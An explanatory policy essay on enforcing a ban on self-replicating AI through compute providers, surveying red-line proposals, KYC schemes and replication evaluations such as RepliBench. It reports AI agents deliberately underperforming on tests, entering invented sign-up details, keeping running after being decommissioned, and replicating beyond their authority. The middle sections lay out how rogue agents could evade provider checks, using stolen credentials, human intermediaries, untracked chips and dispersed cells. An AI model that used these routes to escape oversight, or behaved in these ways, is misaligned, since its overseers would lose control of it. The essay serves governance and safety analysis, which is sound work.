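# Enforcing a ban on self-replicating AI through cloud and compute providers instead of through training

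## What a replication ban forbids, and where computing power comes in

A replication ban prohibits building or running AI systems that, without human control, copy themselves onto other computers and keep the copies running. Scientists have called for one since 2024, and they want governments to enforce it mainly on AI developers, by registering and testing their models. A ban could also be enforced through compute providers, which rent out computing power, because a copied AI system needs a computer to run on. Providers can verify who their customers are, limit what an account may use, monitor the programs on their machines and shut them down. How well these controls could enforce a ban depends on what it forbids and which parts of replication need somebody else's computer.

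### What counts as replication

The idea comes from safety testing. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the extent to which an AI system can make money (they mention freelance work and cybercrime), buy computing power with it, install itself on new machines and improve itself there, and notice when a plan is failing and switch to another. They were worried about scale, because once copies multiply outside human control, a risk assessor has to consider what the system could do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. At that scale, even crude methods such as blackmail or ransomware could do serious harm.

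Kinniment and colleagues left breaking out of the developer's servers off their list of abilities, though many people would expect to find it there. They wanted a threshold that would still be useful if a model's weights, the numbers that define it, leaked or were stolen. Open-weight models don't have to break out at all, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run.

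*RepliBench*, a set of tests for these abilities from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines autonomous replication briefly, as an AI system creating copies of itself that can in turn replicate across the internet. For a ban, a slightly more exact definition is more useful: an AI system replicates autonomously when it sets up a working copy of itself on other computers, and keeps it running, without human control. This excludes weights that are only stored on a disk and copies that an engineer starts and supervises.

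People use the word for three rather different events, though.

Copying the weights is the most demanding. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte, and the copy needs several AI chips working together to run. If the model is closed, the developer's security also protects its weights.

Copying only the harness is far easier. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, and the model itself can stay where it is. *Personality self-replicators*, a post that appeared on the Alignment Forum in early 2026, examines OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness. One OpenClaw agent differs from another only in a handful of text files, about 50 kilobytes in all; the rest is free to download. Even with its history and to-do lists, the agent comes to perhaps a megabyte, which a slow home connection uploads in about a second, compared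 with nine days for the terabyte of weights. The copy then buys its inference (the running of a trained model, as opposed to its training) from an AI company by sending requests to a model the company hosts. That company can cut it off, but the agent can move to another company's model or to an open-weight one.

The post's author considers such agents closer to computer viruses than to an AI takeover, and expects them sooner because copying text files takes little skill. But malware can survive a coordinated police operation. Police from eight countries seized servers and made arrests in 2021 to stop the Emotet malware, and it was spreading again within a year.

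An agent can also start more instances inside an account that somebody has authorised it to use. In a harmless example from the post, Alice runs an OpenClaw agent called BobClaw and tells it to copy itself onto DigitalOcean, a hosting company. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her login to create a virtual server, downloads OpenClaw onto it, copies its personality files across and starts the new instance. To DigitalOcean, this looks like a paying customer starting a server. Nobody stole anything or opened a false account, and Alice asked for the copy, so this is not autonomous replication. If she had not asked for it, or had forgotten that the agent existed, the technical steps would be the same. The difference is whether a person approved the copy and is still responsible for it, which server records don't show.

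### What the calls for a ban forbid

Later calls for a ban draw on wording agreed in Beijing in March 2024 by the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. The scientists agreed on a list of red lines, meaning prohibitions that hold in all circumstances. Under the heading "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval ...". This covers both "exact copies of itself" and "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". Senior Chinese officials met the scientists on the second day and were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account of the meeting.

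The sentence forbids an ability and not just an act, so a system that could copy itself but never has would already violate it. It also requires human assistance on top of approval, so a system that had permission but did all the work alone would seem to violate it too. Alice approved BobClaw's copy, but it is unclear whether lending a login counts as assistance. The scientists also didn't settle whether 50 kilobytes of text files are the system "itself".

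The scientists relied mainly on developers for enforcement. They asked governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and they put the burden on developers to show, through tests or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* makes the same demand. The Beijing text gives cloud companies no role of their own, but the scientists wanted governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", and a cloud company could be one.

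The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has much broader backing, with more than 300 prominent signatories, but it is vaguer. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched it in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026, but leaves their content to later talks between scientists and diplomats. The call itself does not mention a replication ban. The organisers give examples of red lines only in their answers to common questions, and add that the campaign endorses no specific one. One example is a ban on developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Another would forbid developing systems that nobody can immediately terminate once human control is lost, which would cover a self-replicating system that has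 managed to hide.

Both of these texts are about what a system can do. The World Economic Forum (2025) instead listed a kind of conduct, "engaging in unauthorized self-replication", among the things an AI system must not do. The choice affects what an enforcer has to look for, because the ability to replicate can be found only by testing the model, if at all, while actual replication can be detected on the machines where the copies run.

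Governments have mostly named the risk without banning it. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The ministers' statement, reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2024), prohibits nothing, but it lists "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission" among the possible sources of such risks.

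### Whether any law contains such a ban

No law in force in late 2026 appears to contain a replication ban. One sign is that the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, in its list of existing red lines, cites binding European rules on other matters but only the Beijing statement on replication. Its organisers would have every reason to cite a legal precedent if there were one.

The nearest thing to a legal text is *Recital 110*, in the preamble of the EU's AI Act. It lists models that make copies of themselves among many systemic risks, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks. A recital explains a law but doesn't prohibit anything by itself. The Act's list of prohibited practices, as adopted in 2024, covers uses such as social scoring but not self-copying.

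In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, included one enacted US federal statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. The National Law Review's *Illinois raises the bar for frontier AI governance* reports that in July Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and transparency requirements on developers of the most powerful systems. These requirements govern how developers manage and disclose risk, but do not outlaw replication.

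Proposed bills in Congress target abilities related to self-replication. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw AI that exceeds human cognition, and any system with one of six "precursor" traits, which include modifying its own functions and deceiving humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also lists subverting shutdown commands as a capability to remove, but does not mention self-copying. Representative Ro Khanna's planned bill would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026). As described there, it covers only self-improvement, whereas the Beijing scientists' red line covers both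 improvement and replication. Neither proposal is close to becoming law, and Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) notes that the Sanders and Casar bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress.

One objection to that bill would also apply to a replication ban in the Beijing wording. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen complains that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, and that by the sponsors' own account AI already in use has some of the listed traits. Similarly, an agent that can rent a server and install software for its user has much of what it needs to do the same for itself.

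### The four steps, and where a provider comes in

AISI breaks replication down into four things an agent has to manage.

The agent must obtain resources, either money or direct access to computing power. It might earn the money, ask for donations, run a scam, or use the card number its owner once gave it. To open an account with a compute provider, it will typically need an email address, and often a phone number and a means of payment. The provider sometimes also runs a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which customers prove who they are much as they would to a bank. Lack of money won't necessarily stop a small agent, because Oracle, Render and Hugging Face have free offers that *Personality self-replicators* lists as sufficient. An agent that already holds a customer's login can skip sign-up.

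To replicate, an AI system must obtain its model's weights, unless it copies only its harness (the software that runs around the model). Compute providers have the smallest role in this step. If the model is closed, the main obstacle is the developer's own security, even when the developer rents its servers from a cloud company. If the model is open-weight, the system can download the weights. A system that copies only its harness just needs access to a company that sells inference.

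The agent must then start a copy on new hardware. A provider has to supply that hardware unless the agent's user owns it or the agent has broken into it. For an OpenClaw agent, the technical part consists of creating a server, uploading the text files and running a one-line installer. For a large model, it means moving a terabyte of data, renting several AI chips and getting the model to run across them.

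Finally, the agent must keep the copy running. AISI calls this persistence, which means holding on to the new machine and staying out of human control for extended periods. The copy has to keep paying rent on its server, and the provider can switch the server off. *Personality self-replicators* predicts that switching it off will work well against an agent on an ordinary host that is visible on the open web, but less well against one that hides its traces or runs on a distributed network. The company hosting the model can also refuse a harness copy's requests, and payment firms can cut off its funds, though cryptocurrency makes that harder.

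AISI derived this breakdown using a version of fault tree analysis, a safety engineering method that starts with a failure and works back to whatever has to happen first. A model that cannot do all the parts probably cannot replicate, but it may still be unable to replicate even if it can do each part separately. If that is right, one barrier should be enough to stop replication, provided there is no way around it. Stolen logins, hacked machines and self-hosted compute (hardware that its user owns or controls directly) are all ways around a provider's account checks.

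### Who rents out computing power

Much of what compute providers sell is infrastructure-as-a-service, in which the customer rents virtual machines, storage and network connections over the internet and installs whatever software they like. US proposals for customer-identification rules use this term to define which companies they cover.

The large clouds, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, sell computing power alongside many other services. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, are smaller and mainly rent out AI chips, some to a few big AI companies on long contracts and others by the hour to anyone with a payment card. A reseller buys capacity from a bigger provider and resells it under its own name, so the company running the machine may know the reseller but not the user. Marketplaces such as Vast.ai match renters with owners of spare chips, and the owner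 can be a data centre or someone with a few graphics cards at home.

Which providers matter depends on what the agent copies. Running a copy of large weights requires AI chips, so the agent needs a supplier that has them. A copy of the harness alone can run on the cheapest virtual server, so the relevant providers also include thousands of ordinary web hosts that most people wouldn't consider AI companies.

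At the extreme, some networks advertise that they have no operator. One of them, Moltbunker, prompted the post *Personality self-replicators*. Moltbunker's makers promised a peer-to-peer system where agents could deploy and replicate themselves "without centralized gatekeepers". The post's author suspects it is a cryptocurrency scam that will never work, but found it plausible that a working equivalent would appear within about a year. Such a network would have no company to check identities or shut agents down.

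## The argument for moving enforcement from training to compute providers

The scientists who met in Beijing wanted developers to show that their systems would not cross the red line on replication. A different strategy would leave training alone and enforce the ban through the companies whose machines the copies run on. The argument for it has three premises:

1. Replication needs skills such as administering servers, writing code and handling payments. Developers train models in these skills for commercial reasons, so a training run does not reveal whether its purpose is replication.
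2. Renting a machine and starting a copy on it are acts that leave records.
3. A few companies rent out most computing power, and they can withdraw it.

If all this is true, governments would probably learn more by checking who rents computers than by searching training runs for signs of intent. The argument also relies on an assumption missing from the list, that an agent turned away by providers has nowhere else to run.

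No treaty draft or author appears to propose exactly this shift. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are among those who come closest, in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). To stop a rogue AI from spreading, they suggest strong know-your-customer checks, or proof that the customer is human, at cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms such as Upwork. They list this as an emergency measure, and their plans for halting dangerous AI also restrict training. But they also say that once somebody has trained a dangerous system, rules about training matter less and governments have to concentrate on inference, which is a point in favour of the shift.

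*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out a scheme for registering AI agents. A replicating agent would have to present a credential showing its authority to act whenever it obtained computing power, payment or data from a participating organisation. The scheme protects people only to the extent that organisations join it and refuse unregistered agents. It would also work better if registration were required for deployment from the start, because every agent deployed without registration adds to the number outside the scheme.

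### Whether a training run reveals its purpose

In an earlier version of its safety policy, the AI developer Anthropic treated ordinary programming ability, which customers pay for, as a warning sign for autonomous replication. The checkpoint was the ability to complete a wide range of software engineering tasks, each lasting two to eight hours.

A replication test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) shows how close self-replication can be to ordinary cloud work. The testers ask an agent to balance the load on an AI service as demand changes, and watch whether it copies itself in the process. Cloud engineers routinely add copies of a service when demand rises. Copying becomes worrying when the agent ignores a quota, hides what it is doing or spreads to machines that nobody authorised it to use. A developer would train a model to do this job well in much the same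 way whether they wanted a reliable service or a replicator.

Training for some other dangerous abilities is easier to recognise from the data used. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set separate reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*). No comparable type of data identifies a run as training for replication.

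The first premise is weaker when a developer trains a replicator on purpose. The developer might reward a model for copying itself and avoiding shutdown, and an inspector would probably recognise those training tasks if they could read them, but not if they could see only how many chips the run uses. So inspection might catch a careless or blatant offender, but it would miss models that gain the same ability through ordinary training without anybody intending it, which is the larger problem.

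The premise also concerns training alone. It gives no reason to think that inspectors can't find the ability by testing the finished model.

### What providers could do

Heim and colleagues argued that compute providers could act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, and proposed four roles for them. They compared providers to airlines, which check passengers' identities, and banks, which watch for money laundering.

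As a securer, a provider protects its customers' models and data from theft. This matters for a replication ban mostly because stolen weights are one way a closed model can end up outside its developer's control. As a record keeper, the provider records who rented what and how much they used, which lets investigators trace an incident to a person or company. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and whether they are using the machines as declared. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off customers who break the rules.

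In 2024 Heim and colleagues rated record keeping as highly feasible, because providers already collect most of the information for billing and other business purposes. They gave the same rating to shutting off an account, which providers do all the time. Verification was more mixed, because providers could probably recognise very large training or inference jobs but could not check a job's details without looking at the customer's code or data.

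One of their examples of enforcement is disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine. A replication ban would require something close to this. But they classed it as enforcement against particular models, which they considered impossible at the time unless the provider could see the customer's code or data. A provider could easily close the worm's account if, say, the police identified it. Finding the worm without such help would be much harder, and would depend on what the provider can learn from telemetry, the measurements it collects about chip use, memory and network traffic.

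*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require providers to verify customers before their total computing reaches a threshold. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out roughly how many operations a customer has bought. A provider would issue internal warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. It would then verify the company, its directors and the people who ultimately own it, and ask what the computing was for. It would report to the government any customer who matched a high-risk profile, and could cut that customer off if the rules required it.

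Egan and Heim suggested setting the initial threshold at the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. They left inference out of the scheme. In a footnote, they consider an AI model that acts like a worm and seeks computing power to replicate itself, and they recommend verifying that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. But at that threshold, the scheme would never check a small agent.

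Later proposals have often kept this focus. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would also apply KYC checks to customers above a computing threshold, so that only approved users could train the most advanced systems.

### From large training runs to small agents

Suppose an agent runs on eight AI chips that each cost $5 an hour. The agent would take more than 140 years to spend $50 million. A thousand such agents would together spend that much in about seven weeks, but they could spread the spending across a thousand accounts at dozens of providers.

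Splitting up the work is much easier for a replicator than for a developer training a model. Egan and Heim worried that developers would divide a large project into pieces below the threshold, as bank customers once split up deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. They had some reason for optimism, because training works best on one large cluster with fast connections between the chips, and an order of that size usually involves a sales team. Copies of an agent don't need to be near each other or even communicate, so each can sign up for its own server through a website.

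Egan and Heim also expected customers to fall into two groups, with most using far less than the threshold and a few using far more. That split makes frontier developers easy to identify, but a replicating agent would be in the larger group, along with students, small businesses and most other customers.

Lowering the threshold enough to cover small agents would subject millions of individuals to provider controls. Egan and Heim rejected a threshold low enough to cover all AI models because it would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. Heim and colleagues defended their own proposal partly because it covered a small number of large companies, which privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR protect less strictly than individuals.

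Egan and Heim mention a possible compromise in which the government could require a light identity check for every infrastructure account and keep the full investigation for customers above the threshold. A replication ban would have to rely mostly on the light check. That check could stop an agent that has money but no identity to offer, but an agent with a stolen identity, a helpful human or a shell company might still pass.

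These checks are modeled on banking, whose record gives some idea of how well they might work. From 1972, US banks had to report large cash transactions, but compliance was poor until the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Criminals still hide behind shell companies, even though financial institutions worldwide spent an estimated $274 billion on complying with financial crime rules in 2022. Compute providers would start with less experience and no established agency to police their sector.

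The second premise, that renting and copying leave records, holds for any machine an agent rents, but the records have limits. They identify an account and what it bought, but only an identity check connects the account to a person. They also can't show whether that person approved of a copy, as the BobClaw example illustrated. Records are more useful for tracing an agent after somebody has noticed it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that keep running, using resources and acting in ways attributable to an organisation that believes it has decommissioned them. If the organisation is still paying for their servers, the provider's billing records would identify it.

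The third premise, that computing power is concentrated, holds mainly for the largest data centres. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are large enough for a major training run, most of them owned by leading US technology companies. Far more sellers, many of them small, offer single servers.

The argument is stronger on providers' ability to stop an agent. A provider can withdraw rented computing power at any moment, whereas a government can't easily recover a chip after allowing its export. The provider's off switch is also outside the agent. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to interrupt AI agents, argues that a reliable stop must rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. An agent that ignores instructions to stop still loses its server when the provider closes the account, although its copies elsewhere keep running.

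### Whether rogue agents could get computing power anyway

In its 2024 analysis *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found no decisive barrier to rogue agents acquiring the computing power to multiply. If that is correct, provider controls would fail to enforce a complete ban, however well individual companies applied them.

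Hjalmar Wijk, who works on threat modelling at METR, made the case in an online exchange with other AI safety researchers. He wrote that agents with money would have to obtain AI chips, set them up if they had not rented them from a cloud, and avoid being shut down. They could use the many chips that nobody tracks, both gaming cards and more powerful data-centre chips. He said he could buy or rent them from many places with minimal identity checks. Another participant reported renting three servers, each with eight H100 chips, the previous week without any check.

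Agents could also recruit people to buy chips in shops, take delivery through intermediaries or set up fake AI start-ups. If the US and its allies tightened their rules, a few countries with laxer ones would be enough for agents to keep getting chips. Wijk thought agents could find data centres willing to house their machines without asking many questions, or put them in ordinary office buildings, where their power use would not stand out.

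Large models might not need a specially built cluster. Wijk estimated the performance of a ten-terabyte model divided among 20 servers with eight H100 chips each. The servers would have to pass each other about 32 kilobytes for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a connection that carries one gigabyte per second could handle at most about 30,000 tokens per second. If the agents achieved half of that, the chips would run at about 20 to 25% of their capacity. Wijk called this borderline but thought it would probably work. It would still take 160 expensive chips, far more than smaller models need, and an order of that size could attract a provider's attention.

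He then considered whether the agents could be shut down. They could organise themselves into dozens or hundreds of separate cells with different security arrangements, so that discovering one would not expose the rest. Governments have struggled to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks even after spending heavily.

The replies in the exchange were mostly about scale. Rogue agents would have to operate at the fringes of society and devote much of their effort to avoiding detection. To remain important, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power. Growth would expose them, because an operation spending millions of dollars on computing would look like a large criminal organisation and attract the same investigators. One researcher thought it would be hard to stop agents from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop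 them from spending that money on computing power. Another doubted that stopping the spending would be easy, because it would mean controlling who can buy or rent a standard eight-chip server.

They also disagreed about what a determined government could do. One view was that any world able to slow down AI development could also severely restrict rogue agents. The other was that cutting off every agent might be much harder than slowing down a few known companies, and that powerful agents already operating freely could make a slowdown less likely to succeed.

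Wijk, however, claimed only that agents of roughly human ability would be difficult to shut down completely. He did not expect them to obtain even 5% of the world's AI chips, and he thought governments could exclude them from most of the supply and weaken their position over time. There is therefore less disagreement than there first seems to be. Provider controls look unlikely to eliminate every copy, but they could plausibly keep the number down and make each copy more expensive to run. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a small population could do. The police could deal with a few agents running scams, but even a few copies of a system capable of designing weapons would be an emergency.

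### What leaving training alone gives up

The first drawback of moving enforcement to providers is that a provider can act only once an agent tries to open an account or has begun to run, and by then the ability to replicate already exists. Barnett and colleagues warn that regulating dangerous AI after its development and deployment will require much more invasive measures and may not be possible. They think shutting down an AI system confined to data centres would be fairly straightforward. If it has spread to personal computers, they are unsure whether anyone could shut it down, and the options they list for further research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid.

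Governments would also lose any control over open-weight models before release. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if a released model is small enough to run on an unmonitored cluster, stopping people from using it could become effectively impossible, and that even the most advanced models are probably small enough. Sharing weights with a limited group is less drastic, but authorities would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had copied them further. Providers might be able to keep such a model off rented machines if they could recognise it, but their controls would not affect hardware that its users own or have hijacked.

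The third loss is pressure on developers. If enforcement moved entirely to providers, a developer could release a model that replicates easily and leave hosting companies to deal with the results. Heim and colleagues meant their four roles to supplement the regulation of developers, not replace it. In their scheme, a provider could refuse to supply computing power for a large training run until the developer had notified the government or obtained approval. A strategy that doesn't regulate training would lose this use of providers too.

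Customer checks also do little about agents inside AI companies, because an outside provider would see only its usual customer. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes METR's conclusion that models could already start minimal rogue deployments at all four companies it studied.

### Testing finished models

Governments could regulate developers without judging their intentions. They could test each finished model to see whether it can replicate itself, as AISI does with *RepliBench*, and set conditions based on the result. Because the test would come before release, a government could still keep a model's weights from becoming public.

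Barnett and colleagues judged that there were no technological hurdles to independent or government testing of models, or to limits on open release. They gave their lowest readiness rating to software that monitors or restricts what people run on AI chips, and warned that it may be easy to subvert. Providers would need some form of that monitoring to spot a replicating agent whose owner had passed the identity check.

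Testers are also making their scenarios more demanding. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* added one in which an automated process periodically shuts down some of the services an agent has deployed. This tests whether the agent creates extra copies when it faces repeated termination, as well as when its workload grows.

A good result in such a test is weak evidence of safety. A model may deliberately underperform (sandbagging), and users may later give it a better harness than the testers did. A developer can train a model to refuse to copy itself, but people who download the weights may be able to train the refusal away. Barnett and colleagues put models that resist such retraining in their lowest category of readiness.

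Because replication uses commercially valuable skills, many of the best coding agents may fail the replication test, and a government is unlikely to ban all of them. It could instead impose narrower conditions, such as keeping the weights closed, monitoring how customers use the model and requiring providers to apply stricter checks to long-running agents. Providers could then focus their controls on the models that failed. They would still have to find out which model a customer was running, which is easy if they host the model but hard if they only rent out the machine.

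### Whether Anthropic and OpenAI dropped their thresholds

AI companies already have voluntary policies that link test results to safeguards, and replication used to feature prominently in them. Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* claims that Anthropic and OpenAI relaxed these rules just as AI was getting better at replicating. The percentages come from experiments that Palisade Research, a security research group, published in May 2026. Agents instructed to replicate had to break into a vulnerable remote computer and set up a working AI model there, and the best success rate rose from about 6% to 81% in twelve months. The companies' own documents show that both relaxed their rules, but mostly before that period.

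Anthropic's original 2023 policy required stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, for a model with "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability" (quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*). The company replaced this threshold with a checkpoint in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but would not automatically require ASL-3. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought the level of replication it had first considered required ASL-3.

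Anthropic then rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The July 2026 version sets thresholds for two levels of chemical and biological weapons capability, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and for the automation of research. None is specifically about replication. The threshold for misaligned systems might apply to a model that copied itself as part of sabotage, but the ability to replicate alone would not be enough to reach it.

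OpenAI downgraded replication in its safety framework in April 2025. According to OpenAI, its first framework allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower in every tracked category after safeguards, and to continue developing it only if the risk was "high" or lower. Replication was part of one tracked category, Model Autonomy. OpenAI's updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split Model Autonomy into three. Self-improvement remained a tracked category, while replication and long-range autonomy became research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds that would block a release.

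A risk qualifies for tracking only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said its account of how replication would cause severe harm was not yet mature enough. It lists tracking replication again as the potential response if the risk develops.

Both downgrades therefore came before the twelve months in which Palisade measured its large improvement. Only Anthropic's rewrite fell within that period. But Anthropic did not restore a replication threshold in July 2026, two months after Palisade published. This supports one part of the case for provider controls, since a company can weaken a voluntary threshold whenever it changes its mind. It also gives some support to critics of the whole idea, because two companies that once treated replication as a major warning sign decided, on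 closer examination, that the ability alone did not justify their strictest responses.

OpenAI's rules may still catch some dangerous replicators indirectly. In August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Under the 2025 framework, a model at that level requires safeguards even during development. An agent would need similar abilities to replicate by breaking into well-defended computers, but not by renting a server with somebody else's credit card.

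## Experiments on whether AI systems can open and keep cloud accounts

An AI agent needs an account to rent a server, and a small agent may never face an identity check after sign-up. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether agents can open accounts and then keep a copy running. Agents have become good at buying computing power on simulated websites. In spring 2025, a simulated check of identity documents stopped every model that attempted it, but no newer score for that check seems to be public. In July 2026, agents opened accounts on real websites that had less demanding sign-up requirements.

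### What each check establishes

The cheapest check is a code that the provider sends to an email address or a phone. Entering the code proves that whoever is signing up can read messages sent there at that moment. A phone number is somewhat stronger evidence than an email address, because numbers usually cost money and mobile operators in many countries must register their customers.

A payment card shows that a bank will probably pay the bill. It also connects the account indirectly to a person, since banks check their own customers. But the provider sees only the card details and can't be sure that the cardholder entered them.

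An identity document adds a name and a photograph that a government has vouched for. A picture of a passport doesn't show who uploaded it, so some companies also require a live face check. The customer turns on a camera, and software compares their face with the photograph and looks for signs of a live person rather than a picture or recording. If both checks work, they show that a particular person took part in the sign-up.

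If the customer is a business, the provider can check company records to confirm that the company exists and see who its directors are and, in some countries, who ultimately owns it. The records don't show which employee or program has the account password.

Some AI companies already use the stronger checks. Anthropic requires a government identity document and a live selfie to unlock certain features, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*, and it can ban accounts that fail. An agent that copies only its harness, not its model weights, has to buy inference from a company like Anthropic, so it could face this check. Because the check happens when an account tries to unlock those features, it can also catch an account that gave much less proof of identity at sign-up.

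### Limits on an account after sign-up

Providers also restrict what a new customer can do. A spending limit caps the daily or monthly bill. A chip quota caps how many AI chips an account can run at once, and large clouds often set it at or near zero until the customer asks for more. If usage jumps, the provider may review the account, which can mean pausing it and asking the customer to explain.

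These limits affect the two kinds of copy very differently. If a new account can spend $100 a month, eight AI chips at $5 an hour each would use that up in two and a half hours. A copy of the harness needs no AI chips and could run on a small virtual server costing $5 a month, so the same account could pay for 20 copies.

An agent also faces the sign-up check only once per account, so it can start copies inside one account until it reaches a limit. It then needs a higher limit or another account. Low limits make the sign-up check more useful because they force a growing population of agents to go through it repeatedly.

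### The 2023 tests

This line of experiments began at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluations team later became METR. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three based on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, and gave each 12 tasks. The easiest was finding a password in a file system, and the hardest included a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to be the target. The researchers thought that any agent able to replicate in the real world would manage most or all of the tasks, but their agents completed only the easiest.

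The agents had particular trouble opening accounts and often failed to sign up with web services such as email providers, so the researchers supplied the accounts for most tasks. For example, an agent that had to install a language model on Amazon's cloud received a working Amazon account. The experiment therefore mainly tested what agents could do once they had an account.

One agent tried to sign up for web hosting by itself so it could host the fake login page in the phishing task. It ignored the email address it had been given and entered an invented one. It gave up at the first hosting company after encountering a security check, and at the second it kept clicking the wrong part of the page. In a different run, an overseer ended a browsing session when the agent encountered a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots.

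Keeping an agent running was also difficult. The researchers asked the agent based on Claude to make sure its harness would restart within five minutes of any failure. The agent guessed wrong about where the harness was stored, then tested its work with a command that would have shut the harness down if the harness had been on that machine.

Kinniment and colleagues warned that these results did not rule out replication by the next generation of models. The released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, had already completed three more tasks than an earlier version. Nobody had trained it to replicate, so ordinary commercial training had apparently improved the relevant skills.

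### RepliBench

*RepliBench*, which AISI published in spring 2025, covers far more of the process. It has 20 task families, each testing one skill, often in easier and harder versions. AISI lists 86 individual tasks in one part of its announcement and 65 in another. The agents worked in a sealed environment and, where possible, used simulated versions of outside services such as cloud providers and payment companies. AISI tested seven models and charted the results of the best five.

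| Part of replication | Example task | Results in spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Sign up for a simulated Amazon Web Services account, with email and text-message codes | Strong at renting suitable servers and handling cryptocurrency; some success at persuading simulated people to give money; complete failure on the identity check |
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Difficulty with the more realistic defences |
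| Replicating onto new computers | Deploy a copy that can then deploy another copy | Difficulty |
| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Difficulty setting up robust, lasting deployments from scratch |

The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. AISI used pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so these scores can be much higher than the model's success rate on a single attempt. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds about 7% of the time scores 50%.

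Whether a real agent would get ten attempts depends on the provider. A 7% success rate is good enough if the provider allows unlimited sign-up attempts, but much less useful if it blocks a customer after two failed checks, at least until the agent finds another provider.

For the identity test, an agent had to pass a simple KYC check by producing a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity card. Every model failed. Many drew crude cards from basic shapes, while others used image generators or combined the two methods. AISI concluded that models would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system "without human enablers".

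Better image generators came out after AISI ran the tests, and it predicted that later models would score substantially higher on the identity check. But the task used still photographs, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could pass a live face check. The task also represented the kind of check a bank makes, while the simulated Amazon sign-up required only email and text-message codes.

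### Newer results

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the next set of scores in December 2025. On 11 of the 20 *RepliBench* evaluations, the best model from early 2023 had succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. These are average success rates over repeated attempts, a stricter measure than pass@10, so 60% is more than a small improvement on the 50% scores from spring.

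As before, the best models were good at simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at deploying copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI did not score the identity check separately, so its prediction about image generators remains unconfirmed. As of late October 2026, AISI's blog listed neither a second trends report nor an update to *RepliBench*.

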